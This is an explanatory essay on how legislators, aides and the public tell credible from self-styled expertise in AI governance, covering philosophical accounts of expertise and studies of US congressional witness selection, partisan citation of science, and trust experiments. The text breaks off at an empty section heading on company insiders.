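# How policymakers tell credible from self-styled expertise in AI governance

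## Who counts as an expert in AI governance, and why outsiders find it hard to tell

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislators, ministries, UN bodies and newsrooms often need experts in it, but unlike medicine or law, the field has no licence, standard degree, entry exam or register of members. Its advisers come from computer science, law, economics, philosophy, the security services and campaigning. Outsiders cannot test these advisers' competence directly, so they rely mostly on signals they can see, such as an employer, a publication list or television appearances.

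Suppose a legislator's aide has a week to find someone who can explain whether a proposed rule on AI models would work. The aide doesn't know enough about the subject to judge the answer, and hearing the opposite answer from someone equally fluent doesn't help. Plato had Socrates raise the same worry about telling a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper that is the starting point for much later work on the subject, calls it the novice's problem with two experts. Scientists judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's views with their own, but novices have no views in the field, or none they trust enough to use this way. They directly see a person's reputation, and Goldman separates the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be an expert, from the objective expert, who has a large stock of true beliefs in the field and the skill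 to answer new questions with it.

### What a novice can check

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might give a novice good reason to trust one claimed expert over another: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people able to judge expertise (including degrees and professional posts), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An aide with no technical training can use some of these much more easily than others.

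Novices mostly cannot judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can understand the words but cannot tell whether they are true. One example is "This test would catch a model that can help write malware." Novices can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never has an answer in return, Goldman counts that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of greater knowledge. He gives much less weight to speed and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have whether or not they know the subject. An aide therefore has reason to prefer two written memos, each replying to the other, over a hearing where both experts testify.

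Counting how many experts agree takes no technical knowledge at all, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when the count is worth nothing. Take a claim H and an expert X who believes it. The novice should ask how much likelier X's belief is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose X would believe H 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, and a novice who started at even odds should move to 80 percent confidence. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The combined ratio is X's ratio multiplied by a further one:

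P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y reached the view independently and is as reliable as X, this second ratio is also 4, the product is 16, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94 percent. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the novice should stay at 80 percent, even if a thousand such followers agree. The same is true of a follower who agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. An open letter about AI, whether it warns of catastrophe or dismisses such warnings, therefore carries about as much weight as the number of signatories who worked the matter out for themselves. An aide can ask signatories how they came to their view and whose work they are relying on.

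Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, in which the certifier vouches that the trainee has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. Anyone can read a credential, but it is only as reliable as the certifier. This is a problem in AI governance. People competent to judge machine learning award doctorates in it, but no comparable body judges competence in AI governance as a whole. Even where a profession has credentials, they don't guarantee expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise.

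An expert's interests are among the easiest evidence for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole research community is much harder to spot, because the colleagues a novice might consult share it too. Goldman also warns that a community may overstate its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding. In AI policy, this warning can apply to companies with products to sell, safety groups whose grants depend on AI seeming very dangerous, and critics whose audience depends on the danger seeming small.

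Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because once a predicted event occurs, anyone can check a prediction that only an expert could have made. He concedes that novices seldom have a track record to consult.

### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans sort expertise by what a person can do with it. Contributory expertise is enough command of a field to contribute to it, as an engineer who has trained large language models can in machine learning. Interactional expertise is enough command to hold a worthwhile conversation with the people who do the work. A policy analyst who has spent years interviewing those engineers may have it, and could follow a dispute about training data and notice an evasive answer without being able to train a model.

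Collins himself is the model for the second kind. He studied physicists searching for gravitational waves and, according to a review in American Scientist, learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert but could not run the experiments or do the mathematics. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) propose testing for this ability with an imitation game, in which a fluent interrogator questions a member of a group and an outsider posing as one, and tries to tell them apart. They hold that someone who can pass understands the group's practices well enough to make sound judgements about them, as technical managers do. An analyst may therefore be able to explain a subject to an aide as well as an engineer could, and sometimes better.

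Collins and Evans argue that when two bodies of expertise have to combine, only one side needs to have learned the other's language, and that side is the one that can take responsibility for combining them. If a committee's own staff can discuss machine learning, they will work out how the engineering fits the statute, but company lobbyists will do that if they are the only people fluent in both.

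Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, use the term meta-expertise for the ability to judge who is an expert in a field without being one. They separate several forms of it, and they rate the most common, the everyday reading of someone's demeanour, as too unreliable to count. Local knowledge is more reliable. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England doubted its official reassurances because they remembered that the plant had been less than open before, and an aide who remembers what a company told the committee last year is in a similar position. A little technical knowledge is also enough to recognise someone who has less. Their example is a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. An aide who has learned the basics of how developers train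 and test a model can therefore drop the worst candidates from a list, but those basics won't help the aide rank people who know more.

### Real experts outside their field

Some of the hardest candidates to judge have excellent credentials in another field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term epistemic trespassing for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. The leading case in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects. Pauling accused the researchers of fraud, and vitamin manufacturers funded his side of the dispute.

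Pauling's trespass was obvious, but Ballantyne thinks trespassing is more common on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. He argues that someone who knows only one of the fields, and knows that the question is hybridized, has a reason to be less confident unless one of three defences applies. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. The second is that the expert's own evidence settles the question, but then it is odd that the debate goes on. The third is that the expert's skills carry over, which Ballantyne assesses using research in psychology. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others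 when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. Skills do transfer between tasks that similar, but attempts to transfer them between distant fields tend to fail, and the people who fail often believe they have succeeded.

Almost every question in AI governance is hybridized, meaning that it draws on more than one field, so a strict rule against trespassing on other fields would silence nearly everyone. It would stop computer scientists from discussing how courts will treat a statute, lawyers from discussing what models will be able to do next year, and philosophers from discussing either. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. An aide can look for that. A computer scientist who talks about liability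 law and names the lawyers whose disagreement matters is a safer source than one who finds the law simple. Ballantyne also notes that a careful expert can avoid trespassing by putting a claim conditionally, in the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows". For example, a machine learning researcher can say, "If the agency may inspect the model before release, these tests would take about a month."

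### Matching the question to the knowledge

Before looking for an expert, the aide has to decide what knowledge the question requires. AI governance draws on at least machine learning, law, security, economics, ethics and knowledge of how policy gets made. For example, deciding whether to require developers to safety-test a model before releasing it involves several questions, which may need different experts.

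| Part of the question | Knowledge it needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the tests find a dangerous ability, and does a pass still mean anything after users modify the model? | Machine learning | A researcher who has built and run such tests |
| What could an attacker do with the model that the attacker cannot do already? | Security | A specialist in the particular threat, such as hacking or biological weapons |
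| Can the agency lawfully delay a release, and would the rule survive a challenge in court? | Law | An administrative lawyer |
| What does the delay cost, and would small developers drop out? | Economics | An economist who has studied product approval in other industries |
| How much risk may a company impose on people who never agreed to it? | Ethics | A moral or political philosopher |
| Which office would run the tests, with what staff, and how soon? | Policy process | A former official who has set up an inspection scheme |

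The wording of a question largely determines who counts as an expert on it. Collins and his co-authors describe a case from the Cumbrian fells near Sellafield, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster had contaminated grazing land. Government scientists treated the problem as one about how long radioactive isotopes last and how they behave in soil, to which the local sheep farmers had nothing to add. Had the scientists asked about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been among the leading experts, because they knew how the sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the hills. Collins and his co-authors call this choice of which fields a question needs "technical formulation". In AI governance, "do the tests detect dangerous abilities?" calls for the expertise in the first row of the table, while "would a testing rule make the public safer?" calls for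 the expertise in all six rows.

It is harder to say who should make that choice, because making it already takes some expertise. Collins and his co-authors give examples in which politicians or lay people chose wrongly, and the case of the Cumbrian scientists shows that experts do too. Collins and his co-authors propose a mixed group of specialists and social scientists who understand how science works, but the proposal is untested, and few aides could convene such a group in a week. An aide could more easily ask each candidate, before asking for an answer, which other kinds of knowledge the question needs, and would learn something useful from a candidate who named only their own.

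They also don't let experts decide how much risk the public should bear. That is a choice about priorities, which in a democracy belongs to citizens and their representatives. A philosopher can make the options clearer but has no special right to choose among them. Officials may reject technical advice as long as they don't misstate how far the specialists agree.

Collins and Evans observe that political decisions come faster than scientific consensus, so officials must usually decide who the experts are before anyone knows who was right. They also report that the scientists most certain about a dispute tend to be those one step removed from it, who have read the summaries. The people doing the experiments regularly hear the counter-arguments and are slower to make up their minds. An aide who favors confident answers about safety testing may well pass over the researchers who know the tests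 best.

### Too much deference, or too little skill

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), Mittelsteadt, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, argues that officials defer far too much to technologists. He counted four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 who sat on the White House's National AI Advisory Committee in August 2023. His main case is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to study a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The underlying problem, whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, is a question for economists. Mittelsteadt says the task force's 104-page final report gave that problem two paragraphs and spent a great many on how the resource would run.

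von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Montreal AI institute Mila, starts from the opposite shortage. The knowledge needed to regulate advanced AI sits almost entirely inside the companies that governments want to regulate, and those companies pay salaries that regulators cannot match. The danger he describes is information capture. A company can bury a regulator in technical material, or hand over only the evidence that suits it, and a regulator with nobody able to check the claims ends up depending on the firm it is meant to oversee.

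Mittelsteadt and von Knebel disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist himself, accepts that government lacks technical staff and says that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity. He objects to who leads, and to technical people crowding out everyone else at the top, while von Knebel is concerned with who is available to check. One of von Knebel's examples would also fit Mittelsteadt's argument. Four of the 52 members of an EU expert group on AI were ethicists, and the group was criticized for how much weight industry had in it.

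Mittelsteadt's evidence is thinner on one point, because his count combines Silicon Valley executives with computer scientists, and an executive's presence on a committee may reflect deference to business more than to technical knowledge. He acknowledges that nobody can measure such people's influence, and one task force is weak evidence for a claim about a whole government. Still, the task force shows what happens when officials don't match expertise to the problem. Hiring more engineers would not have helped it, just as a panel of economists would not help a regulator check a company's test results.

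### What "self-styled" can mean

People call an AI expert "self-styled" when they think the claim to expertise rests on little beyond the person's own word. The label covers at least three situations, which need different checks.

A self-styled expert may have invented an identity, with a degree that no university awarded, a post that does not exist, or an institute that is only a website. This is the crudest case and the one where a novice is at the least disadvantage, because calling a university to check a degree requires no knowledge of AI.

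Someone may have real standing but have earned it in another field, as Pauling did. Checking their credentials makes it harder to judge their expertise, because the credentials are real. Policymakers need to check how far that field is from the question at hand.

The newcomer with no standing should trouble officials most, because he may be right. The Cumbrian farmers had no certificates, yet Collins and Evans judge that in some respects they knew more than the ministry's scientists. Collins and Evans call such people experience-based experts and insist that they are rare, found in small groups with a specialist skill rather than throughout the public. A hobbyist who has spent two years finding ways around AI models' safeguards could be one. AIDS activists in the United States had a similar problem, and they got a hearing in clinical trials after they learned the scientists' language. That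 precedent is encouraging, but the burden of learning fell on the outsiders.

Calling someone a self-styled expert does damage, so people use the label against their opponents. Sociologists call the effort to define who is inside a field and who is outside it "boundary work", a term associated with Thomas Gieryn. In the scientific disputes that Collins and Evans describe, opponents try to define each other as illegitimate commentators. An engineer does boundary work by dismissing a philosopher's warnings because the philosopher has never trained a model, as does a philosopher who dismisses the engineer as a paid interest. Either may have a point, but an aide should treat such remarks as attempts to win the argument before treating them as evidence of who is competent. Institutions also draw these lines. *Studying the Assembling of Expertise in Global Governance* (2025) argues that money,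 prestige and access help determine which knowledge international bodies treat as expert, while granting that experts also have real knowledge.

In established professions, licensing bodies do much of the work of keeping out unqualified people, but AI governance has little to stop anyone from joining in. Lenoir and Anderson (2026), in *Expert Reports as Epistemic Participation*, examined 19 reports on AI's environmental footprint. The publishers included consultancies, banks, technology companies and intergovernmental organisations, and few were rooted in scientific institutions. Publishing a PDF costs almost nothing, and a publisher may want to inform the debate, win clients and gain visibility. The figures vary accordingly. One publisher, the equipment maker Schneider Electric, put AI's energy demand in 2035 at anywhere from 2 to 13 times its 2025 level.

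The sociologist Lisa Stampnitzky studied terrorism experts, who also work in a field that cannot control who speaks for it. Lenoir and Anderson cite her on a problem that licensing would not solve, which is that even an established scientist who becomes an adviser works between science and politics, where the line between fact and opinion blurs.

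## How legislators find and choose the experts they hear

The US Congress gathers much of its outside expertise at committee hearings, where witnesses make short statements and answer members' questions in public. Witnesses can testify only if a committee invites them, and the people who choose them work for one party or the other.

### From a list of names to the witness table

*House Committee Hearings* (2015), a report by Congress's own research office, the Congressional Research Service, describes how committees in the House of Representatives choose witnesses. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final decision on who testifies. Committee staff, who may include fellows with outside funding, look for witnesses in federal agencies, state and local governments, universities, businesses and interest groups, and often interview people before inviting them. They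 can invite as many as they like. Members of the minority party usually work informally with the majority to get witnesses who represent their views. If that fails, they have a right to call their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, provided that most of the minority members ask the chair before the hearings end.

Staff then telephone the witness, according to a second Congressional Research Service guide from the same year, and the chair follows up with a formal letter. The letter gives the subject and date, and may specify which points to address. House rules generally require witnesses to submit written testimony in advance, and those from outside government must attach a curriculum vitae and disclose recent federal grants. The committee sets the speaking order, which can allow one witness to answer another.

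An interview shows staff whether a witness can explain a subject clearly, and they could confirm the dates and posts on a curriculum vitae by phone. But the procedure, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, does not require anyone to make that call, read the witness's publications or ask a specialist whether the testimony is sound. In 2015 the disclosure rule covered federal grants, but not a company's gift to a witness's think tank or a witness's shares in an AI firm. The House adopts its rules again every two years, and the Senate has its own, so staff need to check the current wording.

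In June 2023 the House science committee heard five witnesses on AI. According to the record that Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, the chairman, Frank Lucas, introduced Clement Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as "Dr." Delangue corrected this harmless mistake, telling Lucas that he was the only witness on the panel without a PhD. Lucas also mentioned that Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. A partner at Lux, Shahin Farshchi, was on the same panel. He urged Congress to fund the national pool of computing power for AI researchers, the project whose planning task force Mittelsteadt criticised, and said it should help start-ups too. His argument may be good, and members could weigh it properly because Farshchi and Lucas had both mentioned Lux's investment in Hugging Face.

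### Who has testified since 1960

The political scientists Ban, Park and You built a database of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 for their paper *How Are Politicians Informed?* They sorted witnesses by the organisation each one represented, partly because a committee can see a witness's affiliation at once but may not be sure of the witness's ideology. They classified about 97 percent of the witnesses into 18 types.

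| Group | Share of witnesses | Types within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | One type |
| Business | 17.0% | Corporations 8.9%, trade associations 6.5%, agriculture 1.6% |
| Local government | 11.6% | State and local officials 10.6%, school officials 1.1% |
| Congress itself | 9.8% | One type, which includes staff of bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | One type, such as veterans' groups |
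| Research | 8.5% | One type, think tanks and universities together |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% | One type |
| Labour unions | 2.3% | One type |
| Other | 8.9% | Citizens 2.8%, healthcare 1.7%, lawyers and lobbyists 1.3%, Native American groups 1.2%, judges and courts 0.9%, religious bodies 0.6%, international bodies 0.4% |

Federal officials were the largest group of witnesses throughout. The share from think tanks and universities rose gradually, while the shares from membership associations and local governments fell. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in the Congress of 1977 to 1979, and recent Congresses have heard about a fifth as many as at the peak, so each witness now accounts for more of what members hear.

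To find out whether a witness's affiliation affects testimony, Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts from ten Congresses. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. Officials used about 32 more of them than private citizens in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The counts measure only vocabulary, so a witness can score high and still be wrong, and a well-briefed lobbyist can learn the language.

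Committees invite relatively more federal officials, researchers and corporations to hearings that have no bill attached. When members are considering a particular bill, they invite more witnesses of more types, and a larger share come from unions, trade associations and membership associations. Ban and colleagues reason that a chair who has not yet taken a position wants to learn about the subject, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it. If AI follows this pattern, company and university experts will tend to testify while members are still deciding what the problem is, and groups representing affected workers will tend to testify once there is a bill.

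Party control also affects who testifies. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses at legislative hearings drops by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by two points, an increase of about a fifth. The drop in officials occurs almost entirely on subjects the president has made a priority. Committees may therefore invite some academics partly to avoid hearing from the administration.

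Committees also need help to find scientists. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that had studied new technologies since 1972. The House committees that had relied on it most were Energy and Commerce and the science committee. Ban and colleagues compared changes in those two committees' witness lists with changes in other committees' lists. After losing their in-house advisers, the two committees invited fewer outside scientists, and the share of researchers among their witnesses fell by at least 24 percent. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the House cutting committee staff at the same time, since staff need time to identify and prepare technical witnesses. Because only two committees were in the affected group, some other change in either of them could account for part of the drop. Both committees have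 since held AI hearings, the science committee in June 2023 and an Energy and Commerce subcommittee in May 2025.

### The Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024

A Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" during those two years. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all 15 hours of testimony. She says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and in one place counts ten of sixteen, but her own list of 21 witnesses is more mixed. Eight are labeled only "tech industry", including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Three more combine that label with academic or ethics research, and two had left the industry. Of the other eight, four came from universities and three from media companies and their trade associations. The last was New Hampshire's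 secretary of state, who testified on election deepfakes.

The list includes no federal officials or trade unionists, although federal officials made up a quarter of all witnesses between 1960 and 2018. The president's party controlled the Senate at the time, and the pattern in the House suggests that this should have brought in more officials. Six hearings by one subcommittee are a small sample, but the shortage of technical experts in government that von Knebel describes may explain the absence of officials.

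Leach then found three ideas that witnesses and senators treated as settled: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development could not be stopped, and that American companies building it were serving American values. She shows how caveats about the benefits disappeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so yet. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's productive uses, without the caveat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of AI that matches human abilities at no less than $14 quadrillion and, according to Leach, did not explain the figure at the hearing. Russell is best known for warning about AI's dangers, so large unexplained numbers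 did not come only from industry.

The assumption that AI was unstoppable affected which policies members would consider, even when they invited witnesses who held a minority view. Russell and another witness, Yoshua Bengio, had signed a 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. At the hearing where both testified, Blumenthal mentioned that experts had called for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

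Leach's evidence is weaker on who influenced whom. She argues that senators took these ideas from industry, and Altman's caveat fits that account. Her example of a shared metaphor fits less well, because Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the genie would not go back into the bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image only at the third. She also gives representative passages without counts, so readers cannot tell how common each idea was. She judges the promised benefits to be hype because she sees AI models as machines that copy their training material, and the progress of AI since 2023 counts against that view. Her finding that few people challenged the three assumptions at the hearings doesn't depend on that view.

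### Three witnesses and one

On 21 May 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership". The witnesses were Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst; and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies. *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, a preview on R Street's website, describes Kak as the Democrats' witness.

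The majority's staff had written a memo of questions for the hearing, including how the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, serves as a "cautionary tale for overregulation" and how far a patchwork of state laws was undermining American competitiveness. Republicans on the full committee had already attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large tax and spending bill, and Thierer's testimony supported a moratorium. The majority had made up its mind before the witnesses testified, even though the hearing was named after a theme and not a bill, which in Ban and colleagues' scheme would suggest that the chair was still learning.

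By Goldman's test, a viewer learns very little from counting witnesses who were invited for their views. If a chair invites only people who believe that state AI laws do harm, each of them will say so whether or not it is true, and the same holds for the minority's witness. A legislator can learn from the number of witnesses on each side only if they were chosen before anyone knew what they would say.

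### Which research each party cites

Written sources go through a similar sorting. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), a working paper that became an article in *Science* in 2025, examined 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share of documents citing a scientific paper rose from about 5 percent in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2020. But documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones.

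The two parties also cite different papers. Only 5.5 percent of the papers that committees cited were cited under both Democratic and Republican control. The gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with very similar content to account for the parties working on different subjects. They also surveyed roughly 3,500 political professionals and officials, and 96 percent of the Democrats but 64 percent of the Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Lower trust may explain why Republicans cite less research, but it does not show that Democrats read research fairly, since a committee can choose every study it cites to suit its case.

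Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, analyzed 424,199 references to 191,244 papers to see how often both sides use the same papers. Among papers with at least two citations in policy documents, the minimum for both sides to have cited a paper, 6.7 percent were cited by both. When they shuffled the party labels at random, keeping the number of citations the same, the share was 14.1 percent. The actual overlap was therefore less than half of what it would be if party made no difference.

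The papers that both sides cited had about 63 times as many citations from scientists as the average paper of the same field and year, and those that only one side cited had about 35 times as many. Policymakers of both parties mostly draw on research that scientists rate highly, but each party uses its own part of it. A source's political standing can therefore count before its scientific standing, and a strong paper may never reach the other side. The data cannot show whether a staff member weighs political or scientific standing first, and Furnas and Wang say that their results are correlations. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026), Furnas added that one side may sometimes cite a shared paper to attack it.

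Witness selection probably accounts for some of the partisan divide. Furnas and Wang assign each committee document, including hearings, to the party that controlled the chamber. A majority that chooses most of the witnesses also chooses most of the people who bring papers into the record.

AI research is poorly placed to be cited by both sides. The overlap in the two sides' citations was roughly half what chance would produce for economics papers, and only 20 to 25 percent of it for computer science papers. The papers both sides cited also tended to be older and were less often preprints (papers made public before peer review), whereas much AI research is new and circulates as preprints. An aide who wants evidence that the other party will accept can check which think tanks and committees have cited a paper before. Those citations give some indication of how the paper will be received, but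 not of whether it is right.

### How politicians rate an expert they read about

Politicians also encounter experts in newspapers, where journalists choose whom to quote. *Experts*, Hanimann's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Lucerne, includes an experiment on how politicians judge such experts. She surveyed 1,191 members of Switzerland's cantonal (regional) parliaments, with a response rate of 46 percent, which is high for politicians. Each read a factually correct quotation, presented as coming from a newspaper article, in which an expert supported either flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening. Hanimann randomly varied the expert's employer (a university, a government office or a company), whether the expert appealed to research or to personal conviction, and whether the expert called for a policy, in this case more money for information campaigns. The politicians then rated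 the expert's credibility on a seven-point scale.

The expert's employer, use of research and policy advocacy all affected politicians' ratings, and the employer mattered most. Politicians rated university and government experts about equally and company experts lower. On cancer screening, a university expert who cited research and did not push a policy scored 5.28, while a company expert who spoke from conviction and pushed a policy scored 4.61. The corresponding scores for flu vaccination were almost the same. Citing research raised ratings overall only on flu vaccination, the more contested subject, and advocacy lowered them only there.

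Politicians who already agreed with the expert gave higher ratings than those who did not, 5.55 against 4.34 on screening and 5.49 against 4.29 on flu. That difference of about 1.2 points is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst combinations of employer, evidence and advocacy. Hanimann assigned the quotations at random but could not do the same with opinions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. Still, it seems discouraging for experts who hope that credentials will win over a sceptic. Ordinary citizens showed a similar pattern in a parallel survey of 2,465 people.

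Ratings also depended on how accountable politicians felt to voters. Those who strongly believed voters would hold them to account marked company experts down by more than half a point, while those who believed this less strongly rated them about the same as academics. Hanimann suggests that politicians who feel accountable avoid experts their voters might see as biased. If that carries over to AI, an official might turn down a company engineer who knows the answer because the company's name would look bad in the press. That is a guess, since the experiment covered two health questions in one country. AI experts are also harder to sort by employer, since many have worked for both universities and companies.

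### Consultations in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have also gathered views on AI policy through public consultations, in which a government publishes questions or proposals and people send in responses. Experts can take part without waiting for a committee chair's invitation. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey, two researchers who took part in AI policymaking in these countries, found that consultations give experts a real opening to contribute, but that hype and the idea that AI is inevitable came to dominate the publicity around the process.

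A government can steer a consultation even when it doesn't choose who responds. The British government titled its consultation on AI regulation "a pro-innovation approach", naming its preferred answer before anyone replied, much as the House Republicans did in their 2025 memo. Respondents also select themselves, and companies can pay staff to write submissions while most academics and small charities write theirs in their spare time. Powell and McKelvey cite a 2023 report in *The Globe and Mail* in which critics said that Canadian federal consultations on AI rules were heavily skewed towards business.

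In *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing their article, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that technology firms, government representatives, investors, consultancies and think tanks dominate the discussion of AI, and that their talk of inevitability makes public participation look pointless. They criticise alarm as well as enthusiasm, arguing that the 2023 letter calling for a pause set off months of doom-laden coverage. Leach found the same belief in inevitability in the Senate, where a chair controls the invitations. This suggests that letting everyone take part does not by itself change which assumptions prevail. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because McKelvey is an author of both Canadian pieces and Leach works in a similar critical tradition. None of the three pieces measured what share of the submissions came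 from industry or what effect those submissions had. Comparing who responded with the changes the government then made would be a better test.

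## What job titles, employers and funders show

The Swiss politicians in Hanimann's experiment gave an expert's employer more weight than the research the expert cited. This is a sensible shortcut for an outsider, because a university department or AI company has already compared the expert with other applicants, often with help from people who know the field. An employer's name is therefore good evidence, but only of the abilities the employer selected for.

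| Employer | What it usually selects for | What the job leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| University | Publications that other researchers in the discipline rate highly, and success in winning grants | Whether the person knows how agencies work, or has worked on this subject recently |
| AI company | Skill at building models or, for policy staff, at putting the company's case to governments | Whether the person would say something in public that hurt the company |
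| Think tank | Quick, readable writing for policymakers, and an outlook that suits the institution | Whether specialists would accept the work |
| Campaign group | Commitment to the cause and skill at winning support | Whether the person would report evidence against the cause |
| Consultancy | Skill at winning clients and at organising unfamiliar problems | Depth in any one subject |
| Government institute | Technical or administrative skill, and often a security clearance | Whether the person is free to criticise government policy |

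Many people have the abilities in the last column, but holding the job isn't evidence of them. Two people with the same employer can know different things. At an AI company, one employee may design safety tests while another, with a grander title, arranges meetings with ministers. A "fellow" may be a full-time researcher or an unpaid affiliate. An aide can find out what a person does by asking who pays their salary and what they have worked on in the past year.

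In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, Turner Lee (2025) introduced herself to a House subcommittee as a senior fellow and centre director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She mentioned its history of more than 100 years and its commitment to nonpartisan research. She said her own research covered the regulation of telecommunications and high-tech industries and the effects of technology on vulnerable groups. An aide can see from this that her expertise fits questions about consumer protection better than questions about detecting dangerous abilities in a model. She also said that she was testifying in her individual capacity, so Brookings' reputation supports its decision to hire her, but her testimony has to be judged on its own merits.

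Someone hired by a famous university may then join an advisory board and a company's ethics council because of that job. If the board and council did not assess the person's expertise themselves, Goldman's argument about followers applies, and the three posts are little better evidence of it than the first alone.

### What the public says it wants in an expert

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, compared the qualities people say they look for in experts with the experts they trust. They first asked 208 American adults, split evenly among liberals, moderates and conservatives, to rate how relevant 18 attributes were to deciding who was an expert on subjects such as nutrition, stock investments and police brutality. Participants gave the highest ratings to personal experience, intelligence and signs of trustworthiness,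 including moral character and financial incentives. Years of education, a relevant degree and recognition from peers came next.

In the second study, 498 adults read short biographies of fictional experts on the same subjects. Güngör and colleagues randomly varied seven attributes and measured how much each raised trust, in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of the answers.

| Attribute in the biography | Rise in trust |
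|---|---|
| Long time spent researching the subject | 0.54 |
| Relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Recognition from other scientists | 0.41 |
| Some personal experience of the subject | 0.16 |
| Degree from an Ivy League university | 0.11 |
| Recognition from the public, such as many social media followers | 0.09 |

Güngör and colleagues stress how well the two studies agree. Relevant training and peer recognition mattered in both, but personal experience had one of the highest ratings in the first study and a small effect in the second. Readers of the biographies also showed a halo effect. They believed that an expert with a relevant degree had studied the subject for longer and attended a more prestigious university, whatever the biography said about either.

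People's stated criteria and their choices differed most over politics. Participants in the first study did not rate an expert's political preferences as highly relevant. But in a third study, 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion, and agreement with the researcher's views affected trust more than twice as strongly as qualifications did. On a seven-point scale, a mechanical engineer with little research experience who shared the reader's views scored 5.05. A medically trained researcher with a long record scored 4.92 when the reader did not know the researcher's views, and 4.01 when the reader disagreed with them.

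The experiments tested members of the public rather than officials, and none covered AI. Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because most people already had an opinion on it, and they say expertise might matter more than politics on less contested issues. But the politicians Hanimann studied also favoured experts they agreed with, so officials probably share this bias. The experiments never varied the employer in the expert's biography, so they don't show how much an institution's name matters once people know what the person has studied.

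### Company insiders

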